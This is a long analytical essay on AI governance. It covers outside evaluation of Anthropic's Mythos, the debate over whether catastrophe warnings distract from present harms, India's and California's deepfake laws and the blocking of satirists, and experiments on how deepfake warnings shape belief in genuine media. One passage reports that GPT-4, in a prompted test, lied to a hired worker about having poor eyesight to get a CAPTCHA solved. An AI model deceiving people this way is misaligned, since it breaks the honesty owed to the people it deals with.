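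But Bovens's definition of accountability also requires someone who can judge the company's conduct and impose consequences. AISI could report that Mythos was weaker than Anthropic claimed, but its evaluation carried no penalty. The partners depended on Anthropic for their access. Schneier and Lie object that a private company decided alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, when other people would suffer if it chose badly.

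Amodei's plan to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's would let outsiders see much more. He has compared independent monitoring by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to the supervision of banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. A law could give evaluators that backing, but under the voluntary arrangement Anthropic decides what happens if they find something wrong.

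## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some critics of warnings like Anthropic's about Mythos object that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. A company that benefits from this distraction doesn't need an excuse, because nobody asks it to explain the harm.

Suppose a parliamentary committee has one afternoon to question the head of an AI company. He opens by saying that a machine might escape human control within ten years, and the members spend the afternoon on that. Nobody asks what the company pays the people who label violent images for it, how much water its data centres use, or why its hiring software rejects so many women.

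The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies stress catastrophes that future systems might cause.
2. The public, journalists and legislators pay more attention to those catastrophes.
3. Their time and money are limited, so they pay less attention to labour exploitation, environmental damage and unlawful discrimination.
4. New laws deal with the future danger, or no new laws pass, and the present harms continue.

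Some critics add that companies do this deliberately, which needs separate evidence.

### The critics' case

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated decisions, has argued at the greatest length that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, relies mainly on the timing of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them followed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

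This sequence fits the argument, but ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier, which gave officials their own reason to worry about where AI was heading. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met in secret to plan a distraction. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

His colleagues Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain why present harms might keep getting less attention than long-term risks. They take long-term risks seriously but object to one way of calculating their importance. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If a hundred trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the project saves 100 million lives on average, a benefit no law against biased hiring could match. Loi and colleagues reply that such probabilities are experts' guesses,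 and that multiplying guesses by enormous numbers only looks rigorous. That is a fair criticism of the calculation, but people can worry about extinction without counting future people. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so the strength of that worry depends largely on whether 1% is a reasonable guess.

Loi and colleagues also point to money and access. The funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship placed someone in the office of Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about catastrophe had influence, but not that Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

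Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying that companies want people to look at a machine that might destroy humanity and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". She also regards the warnings as unsubstantiated boasts about the companies' power.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor accepts that AI poses an existential risk, "but not the one you think", according to the headline of a Vox interview listed in the University of Edinburgh's *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk* (2024). In an interview with Gordon, in *The AI Mirror*, she calls AI "more of a marketing term than a scientific term", because it covers many different tools. This helps explain how warnings of catastrophe could distract from present harms. If one word covers both a program that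 screens tenants and an imagined machine that takes over the world, people can easily overlook the tenants when they discuss the imagined machine.

### Criti-hype

Critics can also spread a company's boasts. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's claims about its own power and objects only to the consequences. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, and critics who warn that Meta can control minds repeat that sales pitch.

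In late 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA and had lied to them about having poor eyesight. His account closely followed OpenAI's own. But transcripts described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the eyesight problem. Harari meant to warn people, but he made GPT-4 sound more capable than it was.

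According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since complained that scholars who condemn technology's harms often go on to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. If he is right, companies have distracted some of their critics.

Still, "criti-hype" describes only where a claim came from, and a company's boast may be true. For example, independent tests supported much of what Anthropic said about Mythos.

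### The comparison with tobacco

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new way to put off regulation: they announce harms, but only harms that lie in the future. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents.

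The comparison fails in an important respect, because a cigarette company that said "more research is needed" gave legislators a reason to wait, while an AI company that says its product could wipe out humanity gives them a reason to act. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls such warnings a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation, since frightened politicians will probably regulate more. The evidence of motive is also much weaker. Lawsuits revealed internal documents showing that cigarette companies knew more about the dangers than they admitted, but Kayser-Bril cites no such document from an AI company.

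Technology companies also still use the tobacco industry's method. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a March 2026 trial that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) finds that the AI risks companies describe in their annual reports to the US securities regulator are mostly legal and competitive, and that many technology companies attribute societal harms to misuse by other people.

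Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, compares AI companies' warnings to the tactics of IBM salespeople in the 1970s, who made customers nervous about buying a rival's computers. Unlike IBM, Kherroubi Garcia argues, an AI company frightens people about its own product, in order to look like the only one fit to control it.

### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

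In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, a second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much each would matter.

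The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
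| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall was just short of significant, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The only clearly significant change in the table is February's increase in concern. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

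*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support a claim that strong. Participants can rate both kinds of harm as very serious, but a committee with limited time has to choose which hearings to hold. Participants also read a few headlines once, while legislators hear from lobbyists and donors for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more cautiously that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

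### Newspapers and government documents

Catastrophe has not dominated news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described some harm from AI. About 25% covered economic harm and 13% covered unlawful discrimination or bias, but only 7% covered existential risk and under 2% covered environmental damage. A language model sorted the articles and made some mistakes, so the smaller figures are rough. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that the press emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks most, though it counts the two as one category.

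In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. They counted how many documents mentioned each risk and how many of those described measures against it in detail.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
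| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unlawful discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The scenario of a machine turning on its makers gets less than half as many mentions as unlawful discrimination. Dangerous capabilities and weapons get more, though these include cyberattacks, which are also a present harm. The environment and working conditions, Bender's two examples, get little attention and hardly any detail.

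She would expect that neglect, but it could have other causes. General environmental and labour laws may already cover some of the harm, and the collection leaves such laws out. Neither study compares coverage before and after the warnings of spring 2023, which would be a better test. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found that online searches about AI ethics, and funding for groups that work on it, had held steady or grown.

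*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

### What companies lobby for

In 2025, 3,570 people lobbied the US federal government on AI, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists and up from 1,332 in 2022. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings, counting each lobbyist once per client. Many of these companies are outside the technology industry, and the count also covers data centres and self-driving vehicles.

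Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic lobbied on topics including military procurement, export controls and energy, and OpenAI on topics including copyright and cybersecurity. Meta and Google both lobbied on copyright and children's online safety. Companies would have little reason to pay for lobbying on copyright and children's safety if warnings of extinction had drawn legislators' attention away from these issues. Lobbying records list only topics, however, and not the arguments that lobbyists make in private.

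Several companies have fought laws about catastrophes, which they should have welcomed if they wanted to steer legislators towards future catastrophes. OpenAI opposed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to be more open about safety, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying in New York on bills such as the RAISE Act, which is meant to prevent "catastrophic risks". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a large part of the $125 million held by Leading the Future, a political fund. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the fund's affiliates campaigned against Alex Bores, who co-sponsored a state AI safety bill.

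Anthropic is the main exception. According to Terms.Law (2026), it backed SB 53 and then progressively stronger bills in other states, including a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. Sacks called this kind of behaviour regulatory capture. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) records that Anthropic also opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, while OpenAI, Meta and Google supported those attempts. Overriding state laws could remove protections against present harms as well as future ones.

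This evidence doesn't rule out a version of the distraction argument in which companies talk about catastrophe in public to seem responsible, then lobby against all binding rules. Von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules fits that version. But companies that want lighter regulation have a more direct argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they appeal to rivalry with other countries to make leniency look patriotic.

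California's record in 2024 is also evidence against the simple version of the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes and other current problems.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many people who warn of catastrophe have no stake in an AI company. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as the executives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google that year so that he could criticise the industry freely. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a moratorium.)

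This answers the charge of bad motives better than the charge of distraction. A sincere professor's warnings can take up as much of a committee's time as a chief executive's. Whether present harms are neglected depends on what the committee does next, and many of the same rules would help with both present and catastrophic harms. If developers had to keep test records, protect whistleblowers and admit independent auditors, an auditor could check the same system for biased hiring advice and for help with cyberattacks.

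But a law that covers only the most advanced models would miss a small firm that uses a simple program to reject tenants. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised systems. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some work can't both reduce present harms and prevent catastrophe, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to keep a model under control.

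Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, tried to address both catastrophic risks and present harms in a bill on AI and children's safety. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that he dropped it under pressure from the industry and the White House. He has since defeated a state senator whom Leading the Future supported, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

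## Deepfake laws and the control of political speech

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks and signed several laws against deepfakes. Deepfakes can do serious harm, but a law against them also lets someone decide which recordings of politicians and jokes about them the public may see. Chesney and Citron warned in 2019 that officials would be tempted to use that power against people who parodied them. An experiment has since linked alarmist warnings to greater support for restricting speech. India introduced sweeping rules in February 2026, which makes it a good place to test Chesney and Citron's prediction.

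### Harms that a narrow law can reach

Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged voters not to go to the polls. Sexual deepfakes harm people who often have no public role and no good way to respond. Rediff's *Matter of country's PM* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court ordered Meta to remove a faked picture of a woman with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and told the police to protect her.

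Legislators can define the harms of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and of fakes that mislead people about when to vote without mentioning anyone's opinions. Whether a woman agreed to a sexual image of herself and whether the polls are open on Tuesday are questions of fact. Acting quickly also matters, because a sexual image can spread further every hour and a correction is useless once voting has ended. A rule against fakes that make a politician look foolish is much harder to write, because cartoonists and impressionists also make politicians look foolish.

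### What India's rules require

India's rules apply to "synthetically generated information". The government portal Vikaspedia, in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, defines this as audio or visual material that someone has created or altered by computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". To qualify, the material must also show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) lists three exceptions, for good-faith editing, ordinary documents and technical enhancement, none of which mentions satire.

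Platforms must use technical measures to block some synthetic material, including child abuse images, intimate images published without consent, forged documents, and false depictions of real people or events that are "likely to deceive". Other synthetic material is legal if it carries a clear label and permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Before a user posts anything, the largest social networks must ask the user whether it is synthetic and use software to check the answer.

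The rules also set deadlines for platforms.

| What the platform receives | Time to act |
|---|---|
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours |
| A court order, or a notice with reasons from an authorised government officer | 3 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 7 days |

The authorised officer may work for the government or one of its agencies and does not need a judge's approval. Platforms used to have 36 hours to obey such notices. The new three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, not just content made with AI, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*. DW adds that officials can rely on any Indian law, including laws on public order. The government described the shorter limit as part of its effort to curb deepfakes, according to IANS's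 *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), but the limit applies equally to text that people write themselves, such as a post about a minister.

A platform that ignores a notice can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that stops people from suing it over what its users post, so it has a strong reason to remove a post before considering whether it should. In *India cracks down on satirists* (Khandekar, 2026), the technology lawyer Akash Karmakar calls the three-hour deadline "the most aggressive timeline for any jurisdiction in the world" and puts a user's chance of getting a court to intervene in that time at "0.00%".

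A two-hour deadline for removing a fake nude is defensible. The government could have kept that deadline and, for political posts, either left the deadline at 36 hours or required a court order. A fake video that might start a riot tonight is a harder case, but a rule could allow emergency removal for a day or two while a judge reviewed it.

### The satirists blocked in March 2026

On 18 March 2026 India's IT ministry ordered X to block twelve accounts. One belonged to Prateek Sharma, who mocks Modi under the name Dr Nimo Yadav. The order was confidential, but X handed it to the Delhi High Court after Sharma sued. Bar & Bench's *Dr Nimo Yadav account blocked on orders of MEITY* reports that the ministry accused Sharma of using photographs, videos and "AI-manipulated content" to defame Modi and of portraying him in bad taste. The ministry also claimed that such false information could disturb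 public order and threaten internal security.

The claim about AI may be true of some of his posts. But Khandekar quotes one joke, "Elect a clown, expect a circus", that doesn't require AI and could not deceive anyone. Bad taste is also no evidence of fabrication. If Sharma had posted a deceptive video, the ministry could have asked X to label or remove that video, leaving the rest of his account up.

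South First's *Delhi HC orders immediate restoration of blocked parody X accounts* (2026) reports that the ministry relied on Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, an older power to block material, rather than the new rules on synthetic media. The case shows officials citing AI fabrication as a reason to silence a critic, but it does not show that the new rules made this possible.

On 6 April the court restored Sharma's account and another satirical one, Nehr_Who, which Kumar Nayan runs, but the posts named in the order stayed blocked. The judge sent both men to a review committee of the IT ministry, which had ordered the block, according to Scroll's *Delhi HC restores satirical X accounts ‘Dr Nimo Yadav’, ‘Nehr who’*. By September Nayan was back in court because the government had blocked his whole account again, Thapliyal (2026) reports in *'NehrWho' Moves Delhi High Court Against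 Blocking Of X Account*. The judge read the order and asked the government's lawyer why Nayan could not see it, according to Jha's *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account*.

The timing of the March block gives some reason to suspect a political motive. Modi had embraced Netanyahu in Jerusalem three days before the war on Iran began. The war then left Indians short of cooking gas, and satirists mocked him for it. X and Meta also withheld material by the cartoonist Satish Acharya, who had drawn Modi gagged, with his eyes shut, and by a comedian who had imitated Modi's hugs. The platforms told users about legal requests from Indian authorities, but most users never learned the reason, so it is unclear whether officials mentioned AI in those cases.

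Another satirist, who posts as Rofl Gandhi, did say that AI was the issue. Alt News' *Democracy withheld* quotes his claim that police in Rajasthan objected to an AI-generated picture of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un with a white beard, a kurta and a saffron scarf, presumably a joke about Modi. If he is right about the reason, the police objected to an image that hardly anyone could mistake for a photograph of a real event. The new rules would seem to require a label at most.

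### Millions of removals

Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, 194 times as many as in the same period of 2025. In *Blocked, never told why*, Surya and Usmani report two accounts of what was removed. The government's press office says that most takedowns in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, found that most of the content removed after a youth protest in May was political. Both may be right, since they describe different periods. Neither shows how many of the items were deepfakes or how many were lawful.

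Part of the rise may come from automatic filters. Indian rules used to require large platforms only to "endeavour" to screen content with software, and Nanda explains that the 2026 version makes this screening compulsory. Like a deepfake detector, a filter produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. As a hypothetical example, if one post in 1,000 were unlawful, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would remove about eleven lawful posts for every unlawful one. Satire would probably be wrongly removed more often than other lawful posts, because software is bad at recognising jokes, particularly in a country with so many languages.

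Two court cases may produce better evidence about the filters. In one, the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has challenged compulsory automated blocking after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court hearings. In the other, the youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, alleges that Meta uses the name and photographs of party leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts (Jha, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*).

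### Who can overrule an official

Indian courts are independent of the ministry and can cancel its orders, but only if someone brings a case. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) points out that the rules do not require anyone to tell users about a takedown order.

In October the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that officials must still give social media users copies of blocking orders, as a matter of natural justice. The police had sent Meta a notice asking it to act against the Facebook page of Haryana 24, a local news network. Mehta reports in *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* that the officer had no authority to send the notice, and that the judge ordered the page restored within 24 hours. Meta had three hours to obey such notices and little reason to check the officer's rank. The comedian Kunal Kamra's broader challenge to the rules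 will take longer, because the Bombay High Court adjourned it indefinitely in September.

A judge with more time can review the posts themselves, as a dispute in Delhi shows. The politician Raghav Chadha asked the High Court to remove 52 items about him, many of which mocked him for switching parties. The judge went through them, ordered the removal of six that he found "profane and vulgar", and left most of the rest up as political satire, according to IANS's *Delhi HC orders takedown of 'profane and vulgar' posts targeting Raghav Chadha* (2026). People can disagree about the six, but the judge gave his reasons in public. The platforms also had to give Chadha identifying details of the accounts behind the six items. Under the 2026 rules, a platform may have to identify a user to someone who complains of a deepfake, and Nanda worries that this could happen without a judge's involvement.

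Deepfake cases can still lead courts to protect politicians from more than fakes. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari. Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that his petition also complained of claims about his son's role in an agricultural company. Courts need to judge those claims separately from the videos, because the claims might be true even if every video is fake.

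### California's laws and the Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her own candidacy. After Elon Musk shared it, Newsom said that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill. Emmons, in *Judge blocks Gavin Newsom's AI censorship bill as violation of First Amendment*, calls the resulting law a direct reaction to Newsom's disgust at such parodies. That is unfair to the legislators, who had introduced the bill months before the video appeared, but Newsom did cite a parody as an example of what the law should stop.

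One of the laws, AB 2839, banned certain realistic fakes in the 120 days before an election. These included audio or video that falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something and was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, even over a repost. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer, and the required lettering was so large that the disclaimer would have filled the screen in many videos. The other law, AB 2655, required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

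Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws, and the federal judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. He did not consider free speech in his ruling on AB 2655. *Almost every first generation state AI law has failed* (2026), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls, explains that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The AB 2655 ruling protects only the platforms X and Rumble.

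In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment. He held that the law favoured one side of a political argument because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one. He also found it too vague. California argued that the law did not cover parody, because parody does not pretend to be a real record, but the state had earlier told him that a voter might have taken the Harris video for real. He wrote that forcing satirists to use a disclaimer "would kill the joke".

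Mendez accepted that the danger was real and that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he objected that narrower rules could have achieved much of the law's purpose. The state could have banned false statements about when, where or how to vote, which would have covered the Biden calls. It could also have allowed only candidates who had been harmed to sue, instead of everyone who saw the video.

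Under AB 2839, a judge would have decided whether a video broke the law, which was a large advantage over India's system. A satirist would have known who was complaining and could have answered. But the threat of lawsuits from strangers would have deterred some people from posting.

Mendez was probably too confident about the alternatives to a ban. He relied partly on expert evidence that Grok and X's user-written notes could correct fakes on a large scale. Less than seven months later, Grok's replies to users described a genuine video of Netanyahu as a deepfake. Existing law can also act too late. If a recording released the night before an election uses a candidate's cloned voice to confess to taking bribes, she may win a defamation case long after losing the vote. A law could let her ask a judge for an emergency ruling but require her to prove that the recording was fake and that ordinary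 viewers were taking it seriously.

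## What warnings about fakes do to belief in genuine material

Warnings about deepfakes restrict nobody's speech, which makes them seem safer than the laws in India and California, but they do harm if they make people doubt genuine recordings as well as fake ones. People would then be more likely to believe a politician who falsely calls a recording fake.

Researchers have tested how warnings affect belief in genuine material by showing people genuine and fake items with and without a warning. Many researchers report how many fakes people spotted, but that figure alone can't show whether a warning helped, because someone who calls every item fake will also get all the fakes right.

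### Skill and suspicion

Suppose people look at 100 genuine photographs and 100 fakes. Before a warning, they judge 70 of the genuine photographs and 40 of the fakes to be real. After it, they judge 60 of the genuine photographs and 30 of the fakes to be real. They now catch 70 fakes instead of 60, so whoever wrote the warning could truthfully claim that it improved detection. But they also reject 40 genuine photographs instead of 30, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real photographs from fakes.

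Psychologists separate these changes with signal detection theory. They assume that every photograph gives a viewer some impression of fakeness, that fakes usually give a stronger one, and that the viewer answers "fake" when the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from fake and genuine photographs, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, describes where the viewer sets the threshold.

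Let G be the share of genuine items that people judge real, and F the share of fakes that they judge real. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and larger shares give larger numbers. Then

d′ = z(G) − z(F) and c = [z(G) + z(F)] / 2.

Before the warning, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253), and after it, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524), both of which equal 0.78. But c falls from +0.14 to −0.14. In this sign convention, a positive c means leaning towards "real" and a negative c means leaning towards "fake".

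A warning like this one improves accuracy only where fakes outnumber genuine items. If half of all photographs are fake, the group is right 65% of the time both before and after the warning. If only 2 in 100 are fake, as in the earlier example of the mayor's recording, its accuracy falls from about 70% to 60%. The warning could still be worthwhile if believing a fake did much more damage than rejecting something genuine. Most experiments show people at least as many fakes as genuine items, which hides the accuracy lost to suspicion when fakes are rare.

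### A warning above a video

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow describe two online experiments from 2020. For one, they filmed an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the speech by swapping the actor's face. Each of the 1,396 participants watched one version. Half first read a warning that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not mention the video below it.

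Participants then rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the genuine video. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, but a helpful warning would have raised the rating more for the deepfake.

In the other experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched real footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The same warning raised the share who thought the footage was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. The share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points. The warning had these effects without any denial from Romney.

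Outside an experiment, people seldom see a general warning directly above a video unless someone suspects the video is fake, so some participants may have reasonably taken the warning as a hint that this one was. Both speeches were also surprising, which gave people another reason to doubt them. Ternovski and colleagues do not know how quickly the effect fades, and they caution that they tested one alarmist message, not every way of informing people about deepfakes.

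A warning can also be too vague even when it is about the videos people are watching. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, when exactly one was. The phrase "at least one" set no upper limit, and nearly half of participants flagged more than one video. Only 21.6% flagged the deepfake alone. Those who flagged a single video were right roughly 40% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, so some people could see a difference between the fake and the real videos.

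Viewers may discount a genuine video without deciding that it is fake. In one of three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a video in which a fictional council official seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder lowered the average rating of his guilt, on a scale from −3 to 3, from 2.18 to 1.49 when the video was genuine and from 2.14 to 0.73 when it was a deepfake. It did not significantly change how likely participants thought it was that the video was fake. The larger fall for the deepfake may count in the reminder's favour, but each group had only about 40 people, and there was no clear evidence that warnings affected the two versions differently.

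Misplaced suspicion can also hurt people who have nothing to hide. Ternovski and colleagues describe a 2021 case in which police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by making a deepfake of them vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye", but video experts found no evidence of manipulation.

### Learning what AI can do

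People more often hear about deepfakes in general and later see unrelated news. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to this situation, conducted with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fabricate news that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to make a poem and a picture of a car built from potatoes. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and answered whether each event had ever happened.

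People who had watched the video about fake news answered "no" more often than the control group, with 16% higher odds, or roughly 4 more "no" answers in every 100. The increase was similar for genuine and false news. The two groups hardly differed in how well they told genuine news from false, with a d′ of 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 in the fake-news group. Guessing would give a d′ of zero, so both groups were nearly guessing. The potato-car video had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

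The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is weaker than the evidence that it taught them nothing. Average bias was −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 in the fake-news group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The increase in "no" answers was significant, but the analysis seems to have treated each person's eight answers as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Participants who were unfamiliar with generative AI before the experiment also called more news false than familiar participants did. Long familiarity with the technology may therefore affect people differently from a two-minute negative video about it.

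Simply watching AI videos may also make people suspicious of genuine ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants realistic videos that were clearly disclosed as AI, and showed the rest videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and had less confidence in their own judgement. The sample was small, and because the later videos were all genuine, the study could not test whether participants also got better at catching fakes. An eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), concludes that people watch videos differently once they know that videos can be fake.

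### An alarmist article and a balanced one

Frightened people may also become more willing to accept controls on speech. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested this with 1,790 Americans in May 2022. Of these, 596 read an alarmist article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation. Another 590 read a balanced article that cited the same research but added studies finding that disinformation has limited reach and effects. The other 604 read nothing. The table shows how each article changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with reading nothing.

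| Attitude | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up news is a problem for the country | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |

The alarmist article's effects on speech and democracy were small and only just statistically significant. The difference between the two articles is more important, but it was 0.17 points on restricting speech and would probably fall just short of significance, judging by the published margins of error.

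Fear may not fully explain support for restrictions either. The balanced article made people much less worried about made-up news, but their support for restrictions did not fall. If worry were the main reason for that support, it should have fallen too. Perhaps people form opinions about regulation slowly and don't give them up after one reassuring article.

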